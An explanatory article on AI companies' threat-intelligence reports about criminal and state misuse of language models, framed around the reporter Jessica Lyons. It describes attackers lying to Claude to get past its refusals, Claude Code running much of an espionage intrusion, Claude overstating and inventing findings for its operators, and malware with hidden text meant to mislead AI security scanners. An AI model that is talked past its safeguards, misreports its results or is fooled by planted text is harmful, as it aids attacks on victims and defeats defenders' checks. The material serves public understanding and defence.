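# Jessica Lyons's reporting on criminal and state misuse of AI models

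## Jessica Lyons's work and the reports behind the news

Jessica Lyons is the cybersecurity editor of The Register, a technology news site. In recent years, her field has come to include the misuse of commercial AI models by criminals and governments. They use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and write prose and computer code on request, and, more recently, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Most of this misuse happens in private sessions between a customer and a model, which journalists can't observe, so much of what the public knows about it comes from threat intelligence reports. In these published reports, a company that can observe attacks or misuse describes who is responsible and how they do it. Often that company also sells the model.

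### From alternative weeklies to The Register

Situation Publishing (2022), The Register's owner, announced Lyons's appointment on March 8, 2022, calling her Jessica Lyons Hardcastle. By then she had worked in journalism for more than two decades. She started at alternative weekly newspapers in California, covering state politics, crime and the environment. In 2009 she moved into business reporting, including freelance work on clean technology for publications such as Silicon Valley Business Journal. In 2017 she joined SDxCentral, a trade site about networking and cloud infrastructure, where she became managing editor and eventually wrote only about security.

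In the announcement, Lyons talked about the hype around each new product that promises to solve everyone's security problems, and said she couldn't wait to "cut through the marketing buzz". That aim comes from an employer's press release and doesn't show how she wrote afterwards, but the hype she described is a real hazard. Situation Publishing also sells advertising, events and marketing services to technology companies, so its cybersecurity editor covers an industry that helps fund the company. Much of the trade press works this way.

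Her public posts show more of her daily work. Between October 1 and November 21, 2025, Lyons (2025) posted about 25 times on the social network Bluesky, mostly with links to Register stories. Their subjects include a state-backed break-in at the security company F5, the arrest of two teenagers over a ransomware attack on London preschools, and LED Halloween masks that anyone nearby can hack. She often interviews people directly. When thieves took data from customers of the software company Salesforce, a Google analyst told her that his team knew of more than 200 potentially affected systems. A day later she had an account from the hacking crew ShinyHunters, who claimed they had had nearly three months of access to the supplier they came in through. Amazon's security chief talked to her about countries that use hacked data to plan military strikes. In an earlier post, she reported a conversation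 with the technology chief of Mandiant, a security firm, about a ransomware crew that had moved on from British retailers to American ones.

AI is one of many subjects in these posts. Two of the 2025 posts are about attacks on AI systems. One is about a self-replicating botnet that spread through servers running Ray, a program for distributing AI computing jobs. The other is about a trick that made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's emails. None of the posts is about an AI company's misuse report, although OpenAI and Anthropic each published one in those weeks. Reporters don't post everything they write, so this is only weak evidence that Lyons didn't cover those reports.

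This account cannot quote her Register articles or judge them individually because their text was not available. It relies instead on her posts, the 2022 announcement and a podcast appearance in August 2026.

### Five groups in February 2024

The company reports began on February 14, 2024, with two companion pieces, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). They named five state-linked groups, meaning hackers or propagandists whom investigators tie to a government with a stated degree of confidence. OpenAI had closed the accounts of all five.

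Most of the groups' requests were mundane. Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft links to a unit of Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and sought help with basic scripts. North Korea's Emerald Sleet looked up think tanks and experts on North Korea and drafted text suited to spear-phishing, which means sending a deceptive email tailored to a specific person. It also asked about publicly known software flaws, including a well-known one in a Microsoft diagnostic tool. Looking up known flaws falls far short of finding a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it.

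Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, went somewhat further. It generated phishing emails, including one meant to draw prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built, and tried to get code that would help it avoid detection and switch off antivirus software. The other two groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and security tools, debugged code and generated text to deceive targets. Salmon Typhoon used the model much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies and notable people. The model declined when the group asked for code with an apparently malicious purpose.

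OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could already do with public, non-AI tools. Its earlier tests with outside security experts had produced similar findings. Microsoft had seen no significant attacks using the models it monitored, and no particularly novel techniques. The examples are consistent with these findings, since an intelligence service can research radar without GPT-4. However, the assessment applied to GPT-4 at the start of 2024, and it came from OpenAI, which sold the model, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner. Microsoft also used the post reporting its findings to promote Copilot for Security, its own AI product for defenders.

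### How a company catches a misuser

The 2024 investigation began with Microsoft's tracking of more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them tied to states. Microsoft knew some of the servers and online identities these groups used, and it passed what it saw there to OpenAI, which could then look for misuse on its own platform.

Once investigators have a suspect account, they can read what its owner typed. OpenAI's investigators use the company's own models to follow leads and work out what a user is trying to do. A single request seldom shows whether a user is malicious, since many honest people also want an email translated or a script fixed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) therefore describes the company's approach as looking for patterns of behavior rather than isolated exchanges.

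Google disables the accounts and projects of attackers it finds and uses what it learns to make its models harder to abuse. Anthropic, which develops Claude, does much the same and also shares intelligence with authorities and other companies when it sees fit, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

Publication is the last step, and the company decides what its report includes. In 2024 OpenAI promised to keep the public informed "when warranted", and Microsoft promised to do so "as appropriate". Some firms also publish figures. According to *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, Anthropic had by July 2025 published one full misuse report and a web page of statistics on banned accounts, appeals and law enforcement requests.

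### What the investigators can and cannot see

OpenAI can read what suspects type into ChatGPT, which gives it evidence that outside reporters could not gather themselves. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, in which some of the workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". In another case, users drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, but OpenAI inferred that they were in mainland China because they wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used there and mostly during mainland office hours.

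Other findings rest on less direct evidence. Microsoft, for instance, often sees the attacker's finished code but not the conversation that produced it. *FragBench* (2026), a study of attacks that hackers split into harmless-looking pieces, lists cases from the reports of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft and rates the strength of the evidence for each. For one phishing kit in a Google report, the use of AI is inferred from the kit's style. Microsoft inferred the use of AI in malware by a North Korean group called Coral Sleet. *FragBench* rates the evidence as stronger for Jasper Sleet, which took part in the North Korean IT-worker scheme. In that scheme, North Koreans take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for the state, and sometimes to steal data. A news story could easily describe all three cases as "hackers used AI", despite the differences in evidence.

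A model's refusal doesn't show that an operation was stopped. The February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan an influence operation (a covert campaign to sway opinion through fake accounts, sites or personas) against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later returned with status reports to edit, and from these OpenAI gathered that the operation had apparently gone ahead without its model. The documents also described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own machines. The refusal seems to have prevented very little, and OpenAI learned this only because the user kept coming back.

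Every company in the business has that blind spot. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warned in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open models or a rival's to avoid being watched. According to the same note, 67.3% of 832 accounts in Anthropic's data used AI to write malware. That figure covers only accounts Anthropic knew about, and the attackers it never noticed could look quite different.

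The reports' claims about harm are also hard to verify. OpenAI opened its account of the Cambodian romance scam by estimating that the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Two pages later, under "Impact", it said that its main evidence was what the scammers had typed, which suggested that they had hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not independently verify any of this, and scammers have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses. The report also contains a conversion error. One caption values a demand for 20.5 million rupiah at $12,000, when it was worth about $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time. Outside evidence is occasionally available. The same report describes a second scam, which used fake law firms to target people who had already lost money to fraud, and the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms had issued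 public warnings about it. The warnings confirm that the scam existed, but not how much ChatGPT contributed to its success.

That last question is about uplift, or how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. Anthropic tries to assess uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, but nobody can observe the same attacker doing the same job without AI. Anthropic's investigators write that individuals now sustain campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. They may well be right, but they are judging from experience what those campaigns would have required without AI, not measuring it.

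OpenAI's February 2026 report came closer to a real comparison, largely by accident. One influence operation it described posted comments from a single AI-generated batch through different accounts. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The AI was the same throughout, and OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts was the more likely explanation for the difference.

These cases also don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical, so someone who reads several such reports will learn only about exceptions.

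### A company's stake in its own findings

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. Users in one cluster posed as ordinary Americans and produced comments and comic strips blaming AI data centers for rising electricity bills. Users in the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI connected them to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI had a business interest in what it was investigating, since it needs many data centers and was itself one of the targets.

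Many Americans opposed data centers independently of any Chinese influence. A Gallup poll cited in WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that 71% opposed having them built in their communities. TechSpot pointed out that electricity prices near data centers had in fact risen, by as much as 267% in some areas according to Bloomberg. It added that a skeptic would expect OpenAI to want the opposition to look like a Chinese campaign. Republican lawmakers had begun calling for an investigation of foreign influence on the AI debate earlier that month, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI adds fuel to Republican drive to label anti-data center movement* said many of them might welcome the report's findings.

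Some in the industry think this sort of suspicion has gone too far. In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, the consultancy Forrester argued that too many organizations treat AI companies' disclosures as background noise instead of using them to improve their defenses, as they do with older kinds of shared threat warnings. That is fair up to a point, since a security team can act on a description of a scam whatever the motives of the company that wrote it. A motive also does not make a finding false, and nobody in this episode produced evidence that the accounts were not Chinese or that OpenAI had invented them. The company's interest plausibly does affect its choice of subject and its language, which in this case included the phrase "totalitarianism with AI characteristics".

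The most trustworthy parts of the June report are those that did not serve OpenAI's interests. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators of the second cluster worked for. It put the activity in the lowest category of a standard scale for influence operations, with no sign of spread beyond a single platform, and most of the posts had drawn little or no response. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported the attempt in its headline and the apparent lack of effect a few lines later. Ben Nimmo, who leads threat investigations at OpenAI, said more bluntly on a call with reporters that the debate "existed already" and that his team had seen no signs that the Chinese operation succeeded, in remarks carried by WNYC.

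## Phishing, propaganda and fake job applicants

The people OpenAI banned from ChatGPT in 2025 mostly wanted help with writing, translation and code. The company described their cases in reports published in February, June and October, which all reached much the same conclusion, that AI made old methods faster but gave attackers no new ones. The cases largely support this conclusion, but they also show why it is less reassuring than it sounds.

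### Three reports in 2025

In February, OpenAI nicknamed a set of accounts that likely originated in China "Peer Review". Their users asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool that would collect posts from X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms, pick out calls to join human rights protests, and pass them to the Chinese authorities. They also had it proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI could not verify those claims. One user asked for help debugging code for what looked like the same tool. That code ran on Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download, rather than on ChatGPT. OpenAI reported no refusals and did not know whether anyone had used the tool.

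The users behind "Sponsored Discontent," also likely Chinese, got further. They wrote short comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Communist Party's Central Party School, but hardly anyone responded. They also asked ChatGPT to translate Chinese-language articles into Spanish and expand them into pieces about American inequality, drug use and political violence. Again OpenAI mentioned no refusals. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador ran the results, often on the same day. The campaign had probably paid for at least some of these placements, since one site labeled its article as sponsored and a user had ChatGPT translate what looked like receipts from a Latin American news organization. OpenAI put the campaign at 4 on the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread, because the sites had wide readerships, though it could not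 tell how many people had read the articles.

In the main propaganda case in OpenAI's June report, "Sneer Review," a likely Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write 220 comments about a TikTok video. The video falsely accused the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch, a critic of Chinese investment in her region, of appearing in a pornographic film. It displayed 199 comments, most of which probably came from the operation. The same users generated dozens of attacks on a Taiwanese game about resisting the Communist Party, and then an article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash. Two of their TikTok videos collected 25,000 likes between them, some of which OpenAI suspected were fake.

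In June, OpenAI also described "Wrong Number," a scam likely run from Cambodia. The scammers offered people more than $5 for each TikTok post they liked, although some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes. They then demanded deposits before people could collect their supposed earnings. They used ChatGPT mainly to translate between Chinese and their targets' languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. OpenAI couldn't measure the losses, but it found people demanding refunds, so some had evidently paid.

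In October OpenAI described Chinese-language accounts whose activity overlapped with known hacking groups interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. The users asked ChatGPT for short, polite phishing emails from invented academics or conference organizers, in Chinese, English and Japanese, and had it adjust the tone or swap in regional terms. They also used it to work on malware. Although they discussed the finer points of encrypting the malware's traffic, they relied on a single fixed key, and they left implausible contact details in their email signatures. OpenAI said that across the report's hacking cases its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and that most of what the attackers got came from requests that looked innocuous. It found that the phishing group had saved time, but did not report how many targets fell for the emails.

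By then scam centers in Southeast Asia were using ChatGPT for general office work. One, very probably in Myanmar, used it to draft announcements, allocate desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. Some of its workers asked ChatGPT what punishment online scammers could expect. Another center, likely in Cambodia, sent Americans text messages inviting them to WhatsApp groups, where half a dozen accounts discussed investments from a script the scammers had written in Chinese and translated in one block.

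### What speed and volume buy

OpenAI's October statement that its models had provided no "novel offensive capabilities" concerned hacking, though the company made a similar judgment about scams. The claim is sound by OpenAI's standard, which was what attackers could already get from public sources. A fixed encryption key is a basic mistake that a group with expert skills learned from a chatbot would presumably not have made. Still, a Cambodian scam center that could always have hired a Kinyarwanda speaker might not have bothered, and ChatGPT made hiring one unnecessary.

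The reason is cost. A scam makes money if the average income per contact exceeds the cost of making and following up that contact. Suppose one contact in 5,000 hands over $500, so that each is worth ten cents on average. If labor costs 20 cents per contact, the scammers lose money. At five cents, they profit from the same trick, and countries they used to ignore become worth trying. Automation lowers the cost further. In the Cambodian romance scam from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist handled the first contact, and human scammers took over later.

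In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model prevented more fraud than it assisted. Someone who asks whether a message is a scam is already suspicious, and a scammer can use a single request to write a message that reaches many people.

Producing more text helps propaganda much less, because propaganda needs an audience. In June 2025 OpenAI described a Philippine marketing firm that generated several hundred political comments for one news post, where they were lost among about 23,000 comments. In the batch of AI-written posts mentioned earlier, the most popular post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

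### Chinese "cyber special operations"

When OpenAI's June report came out, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that such reports would be informative only briefly, because by the next year attackers would be running models on their own machines. Eight months later, his prediction looked half right. The user whom OpenAI's February 2026 report linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that teams in one province had experimented with locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but the same user still used ChatGPT for the paperwork.

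In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help with a user's plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. She had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user proposed flooding Japanese politicians with complaints from fake foreign residents and stirring up anger over US tariffs. OpenAI's investigators found the campaign by searching for hashtags from the user's later status report. It drew little attention. No YouTube video they checked had more than four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

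The unit's wider record was little better. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

Reach is a poor measure of the rest of the work, though, because much of it was harassment, and a threat to a dissident only has to reach that person. The user described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a rumor in 2023. Operators also claimed to have filed thousands of abuse reports against another critic, Hui Bo, whose X account was restricted when OpenAI looked, although OpenAI couldn't confirm why. The user also wrote that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident about public statements.

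The user described AI being used for monitoring, translation, content and internal documents. But one draft report claimed 300 operators for a single province, so the models had not replaced the staff.

### The North Korean IT-worker scheme

North Korea's IT-worker scheme is older than the AI tools it now uses. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the workers traditionally had years of training at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, which probably limited how many the state could deploy. McKenzie (2026), in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, describes a cell whose members unwittingly let an outside researcher into their Slack workspaces. One workspace dates from July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft first observed AI in the scheme in 2024, according to its report *Jasper Sleet*.

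The scheme has grown since. CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) counts more than 320 companies infiltrated in the year to June 2025, up 220%, which implies about 100 the year before. CyberScoop described the same figure as incidents that CrowdStrike had investigated, so some of the rise could come from more companies looking for the problem and calling CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reported that the group's activity had doubled year over year. The company links the growth to AI at every stage of hiring and employment, but its counts cannot show how much of the growth is due to AI. CrowdStrike sells defenses against these intrusions, as do Microsoft and Nisos, an investigations firm.

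*People, Process, Personas*, which Nisos released in June 2026, gives the most detailed account of a single cell. One of the cell's workers had applied for a job at Nisos, which worked with law enforcement to keep the applicant talking for months. The paper's findings, combined with the other sources, show how the scheme works from the false name to the paycheck.

The cell bought personal details and accounts from brokers for $20 to $200 an item and checked that the Social Security numbers were valid. It obtained driver's licenses through state websites, paid helpers in the United States to receive the cards, and altered the photographs. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes workers using the Faceswap app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents. In the cell that McKenzie observed, ChatGPT wrote one persona's entire biography, including a timed five-minute introduction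 for interviews. A standing prompt for inventing careers excluded American employers, whose records a North American company could easily have checked.

AI adds the most to the résumé. In February 2025 OpenAI found suspected workers prompting ChatGPT by hand for résumés, cover letters and fictitious referees. By June, it was seeing scripts that generated résumés in a loop, each tailored to a job advertisement. OpenAI could not establish that these users were North Korean, only that they behaved as if they were. People still did much of the work. Possible contractors, some apparently in Africa, helped fill out applications, and members of the Nisos cell vouched for one another as former employers. Tailoring can also backfire. The résumé that reached Nisos copied its job posting almost word for word and listed tools that had not existed at the time of the supposed jobs, according to Infosecurity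 Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*.

Nisos found North Korean workers reading ChatGPT's answers from a transparent overlay during job interviews, which let them keep their eyes on the interviewer. Microsoft has seen workers disguise their accents with voice-changing software. The evidence that they use fake faces on live video is weaker, and CrowdStrike says only that they "reportedly" do. Sometimes the cell instead put an American helper, known internally as a "native," on camera while a North Korean supplied the technical answers. McKenzie's cell recruited "callers" for their spoken English. One caller with no technical skills or interview experience was facing a client's chief executive within days.

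Nisos' figures show that these applications rarely succeed. Up to 22 workers sent at least 166,893 applications in about nine months and received 76 offers, a rate of 0.046%, or roughly one offer per 2,200 applications. TechRadar's *These actors are no longer relying solely on traditional cybercrime* adds Nisos' count of 21,645 interviews, so 13% of applications led to an interview and one interview in 285 led to an offer. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* gives 0.35% as the rate from application to offer, but that is the rate from interview to offer. The interview count works out at about five per worker per working day, so it probably includes many short screening calls.

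Because so few applications led to offers, the workers had to send many. Each sent about 28 a day, enough for an offer about every 80 days. At the same success rate, someone sending five a day would wait more than a year for one.

**Daily work.** Anthropic found that about 80% of the workers' use of Claude was consistent with holding down a job. Most of it was programming, especially of the parts of websites that users see. Workers also needed help with office life. In one of Anthropic's simulated examples, a user asks what a colleague's cheerful message about a picnic means. The suspects OpenAI identified asked ChatGPT for excuses to avoid video calls.

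Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write code or communicate professionally without AI, and that AI had effectively removed the old training bottleneck. This goes further than its evidence. People ask a chatbot for help with what they can't do, so a skilled programmer who seldom needed Claude would hardly appear in Anthropic's data. The conclusion is also flattering to a company that sells a coding assistant. In McKenzie's cell, developers did the technical work behind the callers, and some workers in the Nisos cell passed their jobs to outside "bidders." But two of McKenzie's operatives were billing a client for work on login software that one of them privately admitted he had never used. AI probably does let weaker programmers keep jobs they would otherwise lose, but nobody has shown that the scheme can work without competent ones.

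A **laptop farm** makes workers abroad appear to be in the United States. An employer ships a company laptop to what it believes is the new hire's home, where a local host keeps it running, often alongside others, and the worker controls it from abroad. Suspects asked ChatGPT how to disguise a laptop's location and had it help write programs that move the mouse or keep the machine awake. They also used it to draft messages recruiting hosts. Hosts have to be real people with real addresses, and an AI agent could not replace them because it cannot accept delivery of a laptop. The Nisos cell found hosts on Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, often among people short of money, and offered $300 to anyone who would take a drug test in a worker's place. In March 2026, Microsoft had seen only early experiments with AI agents among attackers generally.

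According to FBI assessments that Anthropic cites, the scheme earns North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year. None of these investigations found that AI was used much to move the money. The Nisos cell paid its natives in cryptocurrency and used three arrangements. In the first, a worker posed as the employee and did the job alone, which kept the most money in the cell. In the second, the worker posed as the employee but handed the work to a bidder. In the third, a native posed as the employee while the North Korean did the work, and the two probably split the salary evenly. The cell presumably would not have paid a native half the salary if software could have supplied a face and an address.

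## AI in break-ins and malware, August to November 2025

Until the summer of 2025, the attackers in AI companies' reports mostly got advice, text or code from a model and carried out the attacks themselves. In August, Anthropic described a criminal whose AI agent had worked inside victims' networks. In early November, Google reported the first malware that queries a model while running, and eight days later Anthropic reported what it believed was the first large cyberattack carried out mostly without people.

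"New" in these announcements could mean that attackers had a technique nobody had used before, that they were doing familiar things with less human work, or that people without the necessary skill could now attack. The evidence is fairly good for the second and much weaker for the other two.

### One criminal, 17 organizations

The criminal in Anthropic's August case used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can run commands as well as write them. The agent scanned thousands of the VPN gateways that employees use to connect to work networks, helped the criminal break in, collected passwords, and disguised hacking tools as Microsoft programs. It then sorted the stolen data, which included Social Security numbers, patient information and export-controlled defense documents.

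This criminal threatened to publish victims' files, rather than encrypting them and charging for the key as ransomware gangs usually do. The criminal used Claude to work out how much to demand from the stolen financial records, and to write ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic put the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though elsewhere in the same report it said they occasionally exceeded $500,000. The operation "potentially" affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic did not report whether any of them paid.

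In August, Anthropic emphasized that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. In November, when it presented a more automated case, it said humans had been "very much still in the loop" in the August operation. Both descriptions can be true, since a person can direct an operation and leave many choices to software, but they show how loosely the company used the idea of autonomy.

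The criminal had also given Claude a standing file of preferred methods, including detailed instructions for attacking networks. Someone who can write such a file probably knows how break-ins work. The case is therefore evidence that one capable criminal could use Claude to attack more organizations at once, but it is little evidence of what beginners could do.

### Ransomware from a seller who needed Claude

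A ransomware seller in the United Kingdom, also described in the August report, is a better candidate for a new kind of attacker. From at least January 2025, the seller advertised on dark web forums, charging $400 for the ransomware, $800 for a kit with a control panel, and $1,200 for a tool to hide programs from antivirus software. The seller claimed the products were for education and research only. Anthropic's analysts judged the ransomware capable and concluded that the seller could not have written its encryption or fixed problems with it without Claude.

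This conclusion has the same weakness as Anthropic's conclusion about North Korean IT workers, because skilled people can also rely heavily on Claude. In another case in the report, a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well also left most of the malware writing to Claude. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, within two hours of Claude generating the code.

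Even if Anthropic is right about the British seller, it reported no buyers or victims. Criminals who couldn't program could already rent ransomware from those who could, but AI may have changed who can supply it here.

### The September espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

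The attackers had built a system that divided each operation into tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. A person reviewed the results and approved the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and worked out what each one opened, and a person authorized their use on sensitive systems. Finally, Claude searched databases and ranked the contents by intelligence value, and a person decided what to steal. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

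Anthropic's best-known figure is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic was inconsistent about which work this covered. In the full report, the figure refers to "tactical" work, which presumably leaves out choosing targets and building the system. In the summary, it refers to the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in its models, gave Congress a third version in December, the share of work "that previously required humans to do". His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, which would be ten of eleven people's work, or 91%. At 80%, Claude would have done the work of only four people.

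Anthropic based its percentage on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. It could not see work the attackers did without Claude, so the true human share may be higher. It also argued that the speed, at times several operations per second, proved a model was acting autonomously. Such speed proves automation, but an ordinary script can send requests that fast. Anthropic originally wrote in its summary that there were thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

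Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What the experts doubted

Much of the criticism concerned how autonomous the campaign had been. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa called it a hybrid, closer to advanced automation than true autonomy, and argued that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Anthropic's full report supports her first point, since it lists the human approvals and Claude's errors. The headline claim suggests more autonomy than those details do. A press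 release from the same House committee, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", which fits the evidence better.

Others thought the attacks were unremarkable. Anthropic agreed that the attackers had relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and Graham told Congress that they had used no fundamentally new techniques. The fairest reading seems to be that of Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University. He told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial, but that critics who stopped there had missed the change, which was that AI largely ran the sequence of steps.

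Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. Anthropic's figure, however, was the share of the work done by Claude, not how often it complied. Anthropic partly answered his question by explaining that the attackers had lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for, but it did not publish how often Claude refused.

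The most damaging complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic could check its account. Security firms usually publish indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that let other organizations search their own networks for the same attacker. Anthropic published none, as the security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and it did not name any of the tools used. The Stack, a technology news site, contrasted this with an October report by the security firm Volexity on another group with suspected ties to China. Volexity had to infer the use of AI from outside, partly from the group's "nonsensical decisions", but it gave defenders usable indicators.

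Graham later testified that Anthropic had shared indicators with partners, including other leading AI companies. That would have helped those partners, but everyone else still had to take the company's word. The same goes for the attribution to China, which Anthropic made with "high confidence" but without public evidence. Its report also didn't explain why Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose owner could watch them, a question raised by the researcher known as The Grugq. The choice isn't implausible, since the user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement also relied on ChatGPT. But it apparently backfired, since Anthropic says it caught the espionage group within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack.

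The security researcher Daniel Card called Anthropic's announcement a marketing stunt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Anthropic did use the case to argue that defenders need Claude. Graham asked Congress for more government testing of models and for limits on China's access to advanced chips, but his opening statement did not propose restricting open models. LeCun also had an interest in the debate, since Meta had released open models.

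None of this shows that the campaign was invented, and the report includes admissions that a pure advertisement would have left out. The report is decent evidence that a well-resourced group automated much of its routine work. Anthropic also wrote that less experienced groups could now "potentially" do the same, but this case could not show that, because the attackers were experienced and had built their own system. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the approach had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

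### Google's five malware families

Banning an account can cut off an attacker who uses Claude Code. Google, by contrast, was studying malicious programs that contact a model on their own after they reach a victim's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five malware families with what the group calls novel AI capabilities.

| Malware | Purpose | Role of AI | Google's classification |
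|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Steals documents and system information | A model writes the commands that the malware runs | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals software developers' credentials | AI tools already on the victim's computer search for more secrets | Observed in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control | Hidden text tries to mislead AI security scanners | Observed in operations |
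| PROMPTFLUX | Runs a decoy installer and tries to spread | Gemini rewrites the malware's code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware | A model writes scripts to find, copy and encrypt files | Experimental |

Google's description of FRUITSHELL does not mention any call to a model, though reporters often described all five programs as malware that uses one. FRUITSHELL's AI element is aimed at the defenders' software.

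PROMPTSTEAL is the most important of the five because Google had seen a state-linked group, APT28, using it against Ukraine. Microsoft's 2024 report called the same group Forest Blizzard. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, calls the malware LAMEHUG and began investigating on July 10, 2025, after reports of emails impersonating ministry officials. According to The Hacker News (2025), CERT-UA attributed the campaign to APT28 with only medium confidence. Google stated the link without that qualification, but it tracks the group itself and may have had further evidence.

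The malware is disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompts Qwen, a Chinese open model hosted on the Hugging Face platform, for Windows commands that collect system details and copy the user's documents. It then runs the commands and sends the results to the attackers. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalog of hacking methods, lists it as the first known malware to build a language model into its attack this way.

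The technique was new but modest. The malware's requests to Qwen are fixed, and the tasks are so routine that a programmer could easily have written the commands into the malware. Leaving them out gives a scanner less to recognize, but it makes the malware dependent on an outside service, which it probably accessed with stolen credentials. Google did not report how many computers the malware had infected or what it had taken.

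### A university project mistaken for a criminal's

PROMPTLOCK came from New York University. In August 2025 the security company ESET found it on VirusTotal and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded it, and told reporters it looked unfinished or like a proof of concept. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned two days later that it was a research prototype.

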